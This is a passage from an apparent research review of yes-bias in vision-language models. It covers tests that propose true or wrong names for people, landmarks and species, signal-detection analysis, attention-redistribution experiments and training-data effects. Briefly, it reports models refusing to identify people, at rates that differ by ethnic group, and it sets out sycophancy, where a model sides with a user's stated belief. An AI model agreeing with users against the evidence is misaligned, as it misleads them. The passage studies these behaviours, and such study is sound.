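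Caption tests have a different limitation because their false captions mostly match the image. A false Winoground caption mentions all the right objects and gets only their relations wrong. "Is this the flag of Chad?" proposes a single name, and how closely it matches depends on the flag shown. Chad's flag looks almost identical to Romania's but very little like Japan's. The yes-rate on captions therefore doesn't predict the yes-rate on flags, which could be much lower or just as high depending on which wrong names are used.

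MME comes closest to testing named entities. Its subtasks on celebrities, landmarks, posters and artworks contain 717 of its 1,187 images, and so 60% of the questions behind the yes-rate of 42.3%. But Chan and colleagues do not report yes-rates for individual subtasks, so a leaning towards "no" on other questions could hide a leaning towards "yes" on actors. The wrong names may also be easy to reject. In the landmark example, the right answer is in a Dutch town and the wrong one has the French name of a gate. A model could reject that name on general appearance alone and still accept the name of a similar-looking building nearby.

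## Tests that name a person, place, logo or species

Few studies besides MME ask VLMs to confirm the name of a particular person, place or species in an unaltered photograph, and most of those that do have another purpose. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Khang Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied why VLMs get factual questions about pictures wrong. In one example, a model is shown Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, and answers that it is in Beijing. The model may have mistaken the palace for another one, or it may have recognised the palace but lacked the correct location. Asking "Is this Mukden Palace?" helps distinguish these errors, and the model replies that it is the Forbidden City.

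### One true name and three wrong ones

Khang Vo and colleagues asked four questions about each photograph, because a model with a strong yes-bias would say "yes" to any name. One question used the true name, and the other three used distractors drawn at random from the same kind, such as other mammals for a mammal or other logos for a logo. They counted the entity as recognised only if the model answered "yes" to the true name and "no" to all three distractors. They decided against asking the model to name the entity because it might give an alias, part of a name or a broader category, which would be hard to grade.

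A model that always answers "yes" accepts the distractors and fails every time. One that always answers "no" also fails, because it rejects the true name. A model that flips a coin has to get four flips right, which happens 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time. More generally, a model that ignores the image and answers "yes" with probability p passes with probability

p × (1 − p)³

This is highest, at 10.5%, when p is 1/4, and falls to 1.2% when p is 3/4. The check therefore penalises a bias towards "yes" more than an equally strong bias towards "no".

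The same is true of models that do look at the image. If the four answers are independent, the chance of passing is H × (1 − F)³. The three invented models from the flag example all have a d' of about 1.39, but Model A, which leans towards "yes", would pass 6% of the time and seem to recognise almost nothing, while Model B would pass 32% of the time and Model C 34%.

Khang Vo and colleagues applied the check to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. On 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, 9.2% to 22.7% of cases failed, depending on the model. On 2,116 questions about plant and animal species, 6.4% to 26.4% failed. A case fails if the model doesn't accept the true name, accepts a wrong one, or both. Neither the results nor the appendix describing the check gives separate counts for the two errors.

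The totals still limit how often a model can have wrongly said yes or no. A pass requires four correct answers, so a model's hit rate must be at least as high as its pass rate, and its false-alarm rate can't be higher than its failure rate. All four models therefore accepted at least 73.6% of the true names and at most 26.4% of the wrong ones. LLaVA-1.5 7B, by comparison, accepted 92% of the wrong captions on Winoground. The four models can't have had a yes-bias that extreme on these names, though a milder one is possible.

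A follow-up experiment is more exposed to the bias because Khang Vo and colleagues asked only about the true name. They took photographs that had passed the earlier test and degraded them in up to four steps, adding more blur, noise and compression each time, until the model stopped confirming the name. A model that still answers "yes" to a badly degraded picture may recognise the entity, or it may say "yes" whenever the picture is unclear. Asking about the three wrong names again at each step would have distinguished the two.

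### People, places and events in news photographs

A misleading news article may pair a genuine photograph with the name of someone who isn't in it. Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*. They took the names of people, places and events from news articles and asked VLMs whether the accompanying photograph showed each one. A human annotator, who could search the web, supplied the correct answers.

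They tried several wordings, and the accuracy on people in English-language news varied widely:

| Question about a person | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is [name] shown in the image? | 52% | 73% | 39% |
| The same, with "Answer with yes or no" | 68% | 65% | 33% |
| Is the content of the image consistent with [name]? | 29% | 60% | 39% |
| Is any person from the image consistent with [name]? | 51% | 70% | 78% |

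LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the same photographs and names ranges from 29% to 68% depending on how the question is worded. Unusable replies account for little of this range, since they made up at most 3% of the model's answers. No wording worked best for every model. The instruction to answer with yes or no helped LLaVA-1.5 but hurt InstructBLIP, and the wording that doubled BLIP-2's accuracy had no effect on LLaVA-1.5's. All three models are from 2023, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

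LLaVA-1.5's 29% accuracy could reflect a strong bias toward either "yes" or "no", depending on how many of the tested names were correct. The annotated English-language articles mention 2,940 people, of whom only 104 appear in the photographs. If the test covered all 2,940, always answering "no" would score 96%, and an accuracy of 29% would mean that LLaVA-1.5 accepted between 70% and 74% of the wrong names. But Tahmasebi and colleagues also write that the final dataset has around 100 samples of each type. If those are the 104 people who do appear, the 29% is a hit rate, and the model wrongly answered "no" 71% of the time. The paper doesn't report the hit rates or false-alarm rates needed to tell which bias the model has.

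On a set of 200 photographs with place names, Mantis, a VLM that accepts several images at once, was right about the continent only 11% of the time. Always answering yes or always answering no would score 50% on a balanced test, so either the test had very unequal numbers of right and wrong continents or Mantis did far worse than guessing.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also collected up to 20 reference photographs of each entity from search engines and Wikidata, had the model compare the news photograph with each one, and took a majority vote. On people in the English-language articles, this raised accuracy from 63% to 84% for Mantis, 66% to 80% for DeepSeek-VL, 61% to 78% for LLaVA-1.5, and 66% to 73% for InstructBLIP. With reference photographs, the task requires only matching faces between two pictures, without prior knowledge of what the person looks like. The accuracy figures alone don't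 show whether the models accepted more right names or rejected more wrong ones.

The reference photographs made all four models worse at places in the same articles. DeepSeek-VL had the largest drop, from 79% to 62%. A picture of a city usually shows one landmark, and the news photograph may have been taken elsewhere in the city. Searching for "Liverpool" also returned pictures of the football club.

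### How similar the wrong name is

Tahmasebi and colleagues ran another experiment that doesn't depend on the threshold for "yes". For each article, they replaced the original names with others and compared the probability of "yes" for both sets. A model was correct if an original name received the highest probability. A yes-bias that raises every probability equally doesn't change this ranking, so any loss of accuracy means that the model was worse at distinguishing the names.

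The table shows the results for the English-language articles. The last column is for an older system that compares the news photograph with pictures from the web and uses a face-recognition network for people.

| Replacement names | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, chosen at random | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| People of the same country and gender | 79% | 78% | 93% |
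| Places, chosen at random | 91% | 96% | 81% |
| Places 25 to 200 km away | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| Events, chosen at random | 89% | 97% | 92% |
| Events of the same type | 90% | 94% | 75% |

With closer replacements, the VLMs lost seven or eight points on people, while the face-recognition system lost one. Part of the VLMs' success with random names probably came from ruling out people who looked generally unlike the person in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5 lost 16 points on nearby places, which tend to share architecture and landscape. In the German-language articles, it lost 12 points on people but only four on places.

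LLaVA-1.5's 86% on random people is also well above its 29% to 68% on the direct yes/no questions. The two tests score different things, so the gap is only suggestive, but the model seems to have had more information about who was in the photographs than its yes/no answers showed.

Khang Vo and colleagues chose the distractors in their check at random from entities of the same kind, so some are easy to reject. One of their examples is a photograph of a pale tussock moth, a species native to Europe and Asia. The model confirmed the name but gave the insect's origin as the East Coast of North America. It may have recognised the species but lacked the fact about its origin. But if the three distractors were, say, a beetle, a dragonfly and a butterfly, a model could pass by recognising only a pale, hairy moth. Khang Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check without identifying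 the entity precisely enough to answer the factual question.

That may help to explain a disagreement about where VLMs go wrong. In their results, failed recognition accounts for at most about 35% of unsuccessful cases, and most of the rest come after the model has passed the check. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, attribute 76.3% of wrong answers to failed recognition. They offered no names to confirm. Instead, another language model read the VLM's written reasoning and judged whether the VLM had mistaken the entity for a different one. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't compare the methods directly, but the difference is what one would expect if rejecting three random names is much easier than finding the right one.

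A familiar setting could also make a model more likely to accept a wrong name. *Personalization Toolkit* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that can detect this in systems that learn the name of a user's possession, such as "Reynard's work chair", from a few photographs. Some of the test images come from the named object's own videos but don't show the object, so a system that relies on the background would wrongly report that the object is there. Others are AI-generated look-alikes that differ from the real object in specific details.

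Even correct "yes" answers may not tell similar entities apart. Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, broke an entity's definition into several yes/no questions about visible features and chose, from ten images, the one with the highest average probability of "yes". This helped models match pictures to ordinary nouns and verbs but made them worse at named entities. In 76% of the named-entity errors they examined, some questions didn't distinguish between the candidates. If all ten images showed hospitals, for instance, each would probably have a large building and an entrance, so "yes" answers about those features could be correct but wouldn't help identify the right hospital.

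### The same animal in two photographs

A model does not need to know a name to judge whether two photographs show the same individual. Rayeed and colleagues set this task with photographs of Grevy's zebras, leopards, spotted hyenas, whale sharks and beluga whales. Appearance suggests the right answer in the easy pairs and the wrong one in the hard pairs. The table gives the combined results for all five species. A negative c means a bias towards "yes".

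| Model | d', easy | d', random | d', hard | c, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.46 | 0.70 | −0.60 | about 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.06 | 0.68 | −0.74 | about −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.29 | 0.66 | −0.76 | −1.32 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 1.56 | 0.57 | −0.53 | about 0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.92 | 0.56 | −0.93 | about −0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.28 | 0.52 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.64 | 0.49 | −0.59 | about −0.8 |
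| Molmo2-8B | 1.82 | 0.49 | −0.41 | about −0.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 1.74 | 0.48 | −0.55 | −2.46 |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.60 | 0.46 | −0.73 | about −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.34 | 0.44 | −0.40 | −1.34 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.30 | 0.35 | −0.41 | between −1 and 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1.28 | 0.26 | −0.46 | about −0.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.91 | 0.24 | −0.29 | about −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.09 | −1.99 |
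| Pixtral-12B | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.24 | about −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −1.59 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.09 |

Rayeed and colleagues publish c for only seven models, and these values have two decimals. Most of the others are rough estimates from d' and accuracy. For a given d', accuracy on a balanced test is highest when c is 0, so the shortfall from that maximum gives the size of c. Its sign comes from their statement that every model except Qwen3-VL-30B leans towards "yes". For the two Qwen2.5-VL models, whose c is known, this method gives values up to 0.1 too close to zero. Gemma-4-12B's range comes from their statement that only six models have a c above 1 or below -1.

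The first row resembles the invented Model B, and the third resembles Model A. Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B have almost the same d' on random pairs, but very different criteria. The larger model answered "yes" to about 64% of the matching pairs and 36% of the non-matching pairs, while the smaller one did so for about 95% and 84%. Their accuracies were 63.6% and 55.9%, and nearly all of that difference comes from the smaller model's bias toward "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answered "yes" to every pair.

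In two model families, the newer models are less biased toward yes. Both Qwen2.5-VL models have a c of about −1.3, while the three Qwen3-VL models range from about −0.8 to +0.15. Gemma 3 has a c of −1.99, and Gemma 4 is above −1. All the models were tested on the same pairs, so the choice of distractors can't explain these differences. Size predicts sensitivity poorly, since the smallest Qwen model was more sensitive than the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.

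The question contains no names, so unfamiliar names can't explain these leanings either. But the task is difficult even without a bias. No model reached a d' of 1 on random pairs, and species averages ranged from 0.28 for whale sharks to 0.67 for hyenas. Belugas lack the stripes or spots of the other animals, so a model has to compare scars, which change over time.

VLMs do better with human faces when researchers ask for a degree of similarity instead of a "yes". *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports the equal error rate for such a test, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts different people as often as it wrongly rejects the same person. On IJB-C, a collection of face images, this was 10.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If the scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to a d' of about 2.5 and 1.5, compared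 with 0.44 and 0.66 for the same models on random animal pairs. Part of the advantage comes from averaging the scores over all available images of each person.

Asking for a score doesn't help when a model gives very few different scores. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, which answered "yes" to nearly all of the animal pairs, produced only two different similarity scores for faces, which leaves almost no choice of threshold. The researchers excluded it from the analysis.

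### Refusals to identify people

In tests that name real people, a model may also refuse to answer, as GPT-4V probably did when asked about MME's actors. How researchers count refusals can change both the size and the direction of an apparent bias.

Suppose a model accepts 90% of right names and 30% of wrong ones when it answers. Its d' is 1.81 and its c is −0.38, so it leans towards "yes". Now suppose it refuses 40% of all questions, whether the name is right or wrong, and a researcher counts each refusal as "no". The hit rate falls to 54% and the false-alarm rate to 18%. The d' is now 1.02 and the c is +0.41, so the model appears to recognise fewer people and to lean towards "no".

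Leaving out the refusals would recover the original values in this example, but only because the model refuses at random. If it refuses more often when it recognises somebody famous, the remaining questions are mostly about people it doesn't know. In Khang Vo and colleagues' check, a refusal to confirm the true name would count as a failure to recognise the person. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" hides refusals.

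Software that reads the answers can also count a refusal as a "no". Rayeed and colleagues point out that a program searching for "no" could find it in the "not" of "I am not sure" and record a confident rejection. Their program checked for refusals first, although none occurred in their test.

Refusal rates of 40% are realistic for some models. *VISTA* (2026) tested six VLMs on images of people. Qwen2-VL refused between 35% and 51% of the time and Phi-3.5-Vision between 49% and 65%, depending on the ethnic group shown. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Qwen2-VL mostly replied that one shouldn't judge people by their appearance, while Phi-3.5-Vision more often declined outright. *VISTA* didn't test naming, and refusal rates could be higher or lower when a question proposes a name.

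Qwen2-VL's refusal rate also differed between groups, at 50.8% for images of Asian people and 35.4% for images of Black people. If a naming test showed a similar pattern and counted refusals as "no", the model would seem worse at recognising Asian people even if it recognised both groups equally well. Reporting refusals separately for right and wrong names would avoid this, but the person tests described here don't do so.

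### Real flags with wrong country names

There appears to be no published test that shows VLMs real flags and proposes the wrong country. An Vo and colleagues ask a similar question, "Is this the flag of [country]?", in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), but they added or removed a star or stripe on every flag, so the correct answer is always "no". A "yes" may mean that the model recognised the country and missed the change. The test also has no unaltered flags, so it gives no hit rate from which to calculate d' or c.

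It is therefore unknown how often VLMs accept "Romania" or "Japan" for Chad's flag. The limits from Khang Vo and colleagues' check suggest that recent models would reject most randomly chosen countries, if flags are about as familiar to them as logos and landmarks. Those limits don't apply to look-alike flags, and a randomly chosen country will rarely have a flag as similar to Chad's as Romania's is.

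## Causes: experiments on attention, and the training data

Tests with named people, places and species show how often a model accepts a wrong name, but not the cause. It could be the way the model processes the image and the question, or the examples it learned from. Chan and colleagues tested the first possibility in LLaVA-1.5 7B by changing where the model attends.

### Attention to the system text, the image and the question

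In each layer, attention lets each position in the input take in information from itself and earlier positions, in proportion to weights that add up to 1. A position with large weights on the image patches therefore draws heavily on the picture.

Chan and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The system part is everything before the image, including an opening marker and standing instructions. The image part consists of the image patches, and the text part is the user's question. Studies they cite found that the system part often receives more than 70% of the attention, although it contains nothing about the image or question. Much of this attention goes to "attention sinks", tokens that receive large attention weights but carry little meaning.

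Many researchers think that VLMs report things that aren't there because they pay too little attention to the image. Chan and colleagues call this the image-centric hypothesis. Their own system-mediated hypothesis is that the system part of the input takes up attention that the model needs for both the image and the question.

To compare the two, they removed all the attention from one part (the source) and divided it between the other two (the recipients) in proportion to what each already had:

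new weight of the source = 0

new weight of a recipient = its old weight + source's old weight × (its old weight / old weights of both recipients together)

Suppose the system part has 70% of the attention, the image 10% and the question 20%. If all of the system part's attention is divided between the image and the question in proportion to their shares, the image ends up with about 33% and the question with about 67%, so the question still has twice the weight of the image.

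Emptying the question instead would also increase attention to the image, so if the image-centric hypothesis is right, emptying either part should reduce the yes-bias by about the same amount. Under the system-mediated hypothesis, emptying the system part should reduce it more.

Chan and colleagues split the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B's decoder, the part that produces text, into four groups of eight. The improvements from redistributing attention came almost entirely from the last group, layers 25 to 32. Redistribution always lowered accuracy in the first two groups and brought no consistent gain in the third. Moving 10% to 30% of the attention in all layers at once also mostly lowered accuracy.

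### The effect of emptying the system part

The table compares the unmodified model with the same model after Chan and colleagues redistributed the system part's attention in the last quarter. BEAF consists of questions about objects in photographs before and after those objects were digitally removed. d' and c are calculated from the reported accuracies and yes-rates.

| Benchmark | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
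|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |
| NaturalBench (yes/no) | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
| BEAF | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → +0.28 |
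| POPE, adversarial | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |
| POPE, random | 49.7% → 42.0% | 90.4% → 88.7% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | +0.28 → +0.75 |

The yes-rate fell on every benchmark. Paired accuracy rose from 7.4% to 19.5% on Winoground and from 9.8% to 19.1% on HallusionBench, but both remained below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

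Emptying the question part was much less effective, with yes-rates of 84.2% on HallusionBench and 92.0% on Winoground. Two methods that only increase attention to the image left the HallusionBench yes-rate at 90.2% and 88.2%. These results favour the system-mediated hypothesis. However, doubling attention to the image in selected parts of the model still improved accuracy on POPE, giving the best overall result of 87.7%, compared with 86.9% for the unmodified model.

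Chan and colleagues also removed the attention on the system part without giving it to the other parts. This had little effect, with yes-rates of 89.3% on HallusionBench and 94.8% on Winoground. So the extra weight on the image and the question is what matters, and the system text does not itself push the model towards "yes".

They then moved attention from one part to only one other. On HallusionBench, moving it from the system part to the question lowered the yes-rate to 39.1% and raised accuracy to 58.0%. Moving it to the image instead gave a yes-rate of 65.8% and an accuracy of 51.5%. Moving it to the question also worked better on NaturalBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground, while the two were practically tied on BEAF. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only the image gets too little attention. But a model that always answered "no" would score 57.8% on HallusionBench, barely below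 58.0%, so much of the accuracy gain there could come from answering "no" more often.

### A coarse match, or a higher threshold?

MME is the important exception for questions about identity. Accuracy fell by six points, and the hit rate fell from 71% to 52%, so the altered model rejected nearly half of the right options. Most of MME's questions are about actors, landmarks, film posters and artworks, so suppressing "yes" can harm performance on recognition tests even while improving it on tests of captions and charts. The results aren't separated by subtask, so the landmark questions may have suffered less or more than the rest.

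Chan and colleagues explain the exception by proposing that the model relies on a coarse impression and defaults to "yes" when that isn't enough. They think heavy attention to the system part causes this by making the model blend the image and the question. Redistributing that attention would then help with fine detail and hurt where a rough match works well, as it often does for landmarks. The POPE results seem to fit this explanation, since accuracy rose only in the adversarial version, where the absent objects suit the scene.

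As evidence, the paper reports that the model's internal states for the image and the question became less alike after redistribution. Their average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, fell by roughly a third on each benchmark. But both sets of states had been drawing on the same system tokens, and removing that shared source could make them less alike even if neither became more detailed.

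The values of d' and c suggest that, for LLaVA-1.5 7B, redistribution mostly acts like a higher threshold for answering "yes", which is a simpler explanation than access to finer detail. Access to finer detail should raise d' on the benchmarks that need it, but d' fell on Winoground and NaturalBench and barely changed on SugarCrepe and HallusionBench. It rose slightly on BEAF and adversarial POPE, but also on random POPE, where a rough impression should be enough. The criterion moved towards "no" on every benchmark, by between 0.43 and 1.11. This raised accuracy where the unmodified model had been too ready to answer "yes", and lowered it on MME, where the model already leaned towards "no". This interpretation depends on the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, and d' is imprecise when hit rates are close to 1, as they are on SugarCrepe.

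Two other results from Chan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Redistribution raised paired accuracy by 13 points on NaturalBench's yes/no questions, but by only two points, from 39.5% to 41.5%, on its questions with options A and B. Seeing finer detail should have helped with both kinds of question. The researchers also showed the model a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries and asked it to say whether the scene was normal and explain its answer. The unmodified model answered "yes" and the altered one answered "no", though both described the topping as untypical.

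### Larger and newer models

LLaVA-NeXT 7B responded in much the same way on most benchmarks. Its yes-rate fell from 87.2% to 61.5% on HallusionBench and from 91.3% to 76.8% on Winoground. But its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. A higher threshold for saying "yes" can't explain that drop, because answering "no" to every question would score 50%. The altered model must either have given more wrong answers than right ones or have often given neither a "yes" nor a "no". An earlier bias towards "no" doesn't explain the drop either, because the model leaned towards "yes" on MME before it was altered. One possible cause is that the model lost the rough matching that Chan and colleagues describe.

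In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the same redistribution made the yes-bias worse on some tests. The yes-rate rose from 74.4% to 79.3% on Winoground and from 61.3% to 65.8% on NaturalBench, and fell by only two points on HallusionBench. Moving all of the attention to either the image or the question still helped, raising accuracy on HallusionBench from 50.9% to about 61% in both cases.

The accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B, the only model tested from outside the LLaVA family, changed by less than 0.3 points on each of the six benchmarks in the test. Chan and colleagues still count this as support because accuracy again fell only on MME. But that fall, from 86.56% to 86.41%, amounts to about four questions out of 2,374, which is weak evidence. A more informative result came from moving attention from the question to the image, which lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on SugarCrepe from 77.1% to 72.7%. This counts against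 the image-centric hypothesis outside the LLaVA family. Chan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL may distribute attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and the language model together, but they did not test this. They report no yes-rates for the model, so a small shift toward yes or no could have gone unnoticed.

### Why "yes" would be the default

Even if a model falls back on a default when the evidence is weak, that default could just as well be "no", as it often is in text-only models. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer a yes/no question. In *RBCorr* (2026), all the text models tested leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no datasets. But Bhatt and Ivanova found a leaning towards "yes" on questions about the properties of things, and *Benchmarking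 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in both directions, depending on the model. Still, a VLM does not obviously inherit a "yes" default from the language model inside it.

The usual explanation for yes-bias is the data that developers use to train VLMs to answer questions about images. People who write such questions tend to ask about what they can see, as *BinaryVQA* (2023) points out, so "yes" is more often correct. Two other works from 2023 tried to counter this by adding questions whose correct answer is "no". One of them, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced the LRV-Instruction dataset, for which GPT-4 wrote instructions that mention absent objects, give objects in the image the wrong attributes, or contain false knowledge.

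The other, *CIEM* (2023), used a language model to turn image captions into pairs of questions. If a caption mentions a dog in a basket, "Is there a dog?" is labeled "yes", and a question about something the caption doesn't mention is labeled "no". Captions omit much of what an image shows, so some of those "no" labels are probably wrong.

A widely used survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), repeats the explanation that mostly positive instructions lead models to answer "yes" constantly. But adding negative examples also adds new content, so any improvement that follows doesn't prove that the balance of answers was the cause.

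### Changing the ratio of "yes" to "no"

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *SVIT* by varying the balance of "yes" and "no" answers in the training data. They had GPT-4 write 4.2 million questions and answers about images, then fine-tuned an early LLaVA model on random samples of 80,000. Yes/no questions made up 7.5% of a sample, with about 20 "yes" answers for every "no". The resulting model answered "yes" to 1,393 of MME's 2,374 questions, or 59%, although "yes" is correct for only half of them.

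Zhao and colleagues then dropped some of the training questions with "yes" answers. With eight "yes" answers for every "no", the model gave the two answers about equally often. With equal numbers, it was very likely to answer "no" to any question, so balancing the training data changed the model's bias but did not make it neutral.

They don't explain this surprising result. One possibility is that the model already leaned towards "no", and a large majority of "yes" answers had been offsetting this. Another is that the model was trained on far fewer yes/no questions, because dropping enough "yes" answers to reach a ratio of 1 to 1 reduced these questions from 7.5% of the data to less than 1%. Replacing "yes" questions with "no" questions would have changed the ratio without changing the number of yes/no questions.

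The more balanced data helped more with some kinds of question than with others. MME scores each subtask by adding accuracy and paired accuracy, for a maximum of 200. The table compares the random sample with the 8-to-1 sample.

| MME subtask | About 20 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 90.0 | 120.0 |
| Celebrities | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| Landmarks | 148.3 | 137.8 |
| Film posters | 143.2 | 133.7 |
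| Artworks | 111.0 | 105.3 |

The object existence score rose by 30 points, but scores fell on three of the four subtasks on people, places and works. This resembles the effect of moving attention in LLaVA-1.5 7B, where answering "yes" less often improved results on objects in the adversarial version of POPE but worsened them on MME. However, the celebrity score rose, and the differences are small enough that a second training run might change some of them.

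### A stronger yes-bias without any "yes" in the training data

Fine-tuning can also push a model toward answering yes even when the training data contains no yes/no questions. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, numbers and parts, such as "What color is the handle in the image?" On adversarial POPE, the yes-rate rose from 43.0% to 61.7%. The hit rate rose from 75% to 89% and the false-alarm rate from 11% to 35%, so c fell from +0.27 to −0.41 and d' from 1.88 to 1.60.

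The training method compared each correct answer with two wrong ones, but this comparison did not cause the shift, since a version that learned only from the correct answers had a yes-rate of 58.8%. An earlier version had a faulty training objective, in which 97% of the positions counted were placeholders for the image. That version learned almost nothing about which answers were right, yet its yes-rate averaged 86.3%.

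The training questions may be part of the explanation. They are all about objects that are in the picture, so a model could learn that any object mentioned in a question is present. It would then lean towards "yes" on POPE without ever having seen "yes" as an answer. Chodavarapu did not test this, but if it is true, counting "yes" and "no" labels misses part of the imbalance. Questions such as "When was Mukden Palace built?" could have a similar effect on named entities, because the name in such a question nearly always matches the picture.

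The shift also affected the word "true". Chodavarapu tested the models on statements about positions, about half of which were correct. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "true" to 74% or 98.5% of the statements, depending on the order of the two options. After training on all the question types, or on all except the spatial ones, it answered "true" to between 92% and 100% of the statements in either order. Training on spatial questions alone did not have this effect.

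Unbalanced examples can affect a model's answers even without training. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used a language model to judge whether answers about videos were correct, and changed only the worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples ended in "yes", the judge accepted about 30 percentage points more answers on one dataset and 20 more on another. When most ended in "no", there was no matching drop.

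Training images can be unbalanced as well. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) found that VLMs usually report an optical illusion even in pictures altered to remove it. The paper hypothesizes that nearly all illusion pictures on the web are genuine, so a model learns to connect the look of an illusion with the usual answer. The models made the same mistake on multiple-choice questions, so a preference for the word "yes" can't be the whole cause. The paper did not test its hypothesis by changing the training data.

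### What post-training changes

Question-and-answer data is one part of post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Another part is preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Wadhawan and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and the models' bias towards "yes" on NaturalBench weakened and began to turn into a bias towards "no". They attribute this to better perception and reasoning. But better perception alone should move the yes-rate towards 50%, not past it, so the training probably also changed the models' threshold for answering "yes".

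Laubrock looked more closely at what such training changes, though only in text models, by comparing six base models, which had been through pretraining only, with their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0, where positive values mean a leaning towards "False". Yet a simple classifier trained on their internal states separated true statements from false ones perfectly, so the models had the information but did not use it properly in their answers.

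Fine-tuning on example dialogues largely fixed this, raising the d' of the answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus. But when the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average. In OLMo 2, it also moved the criterion strongly towards "human". The dialogues used to train OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, but Laubrock found none about whether a text was written by an AI. The improvement may therefore depend on relevant examples, although a search of the training data can't prove that.

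Laubrock also swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states at the positions of the text being judged did not change the models' judgments of authorship. Swapping the states at the later positions, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the effect of the fine-tuning. If VLMs work in a similar way, post-training could change how readily a model confirms "Chad" without changing how it represents the flag, but that would need a test with images.

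Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments. With correct labels, d' on new news articles reached 4.28. With random labels, d' stayed near zero, as expected, but the criterion varied between −1.10 and +2.33 across three training runs. Some of these models were strongly biased towards one answer and some towards the other, although the random labels gave no valid basis for either bias. Zhao and colleagues report only one result for each ratio of "yes" to "no", so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the pattern they found.

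## User opinions: how a yes-bias differs from sycophancy

If a user writes "I think this is the flag of Chad. Is it?" and a model wrongly answers "yes", the answer alone doesn't show whether the model has a yes-bias or is siding with the user. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of text models, defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. Measuring sycophancy therefore takes at least two prompts, one with the user's view and one without it. A yes-bias can be measured with neutral questions alone.

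### One flag and four prompts

Suppose a model is shown the flag of Mali and asked, "Is this the flag of Chad?" The right answer is "no". The table compares two simplified models. One always answers "yes", whatever the user's view. The other recognises the flag and has no yes-bias, but always agrees with the user.

| Prompt | Model with only a yes-bias | Model that is only sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
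| "Is this the flag of Chad?" | "yes" | "no" |
| "I think this is the flag of Chad. Is it?" | "yes" | "yes" |
| "I don't think this is the flag of Chad. Is it?" | "yes" | "no" |
| The neutral question, followed by an objection to the model's answer | "yes", and still "yes" after the objection | "no", changed to "yes" after the objection |

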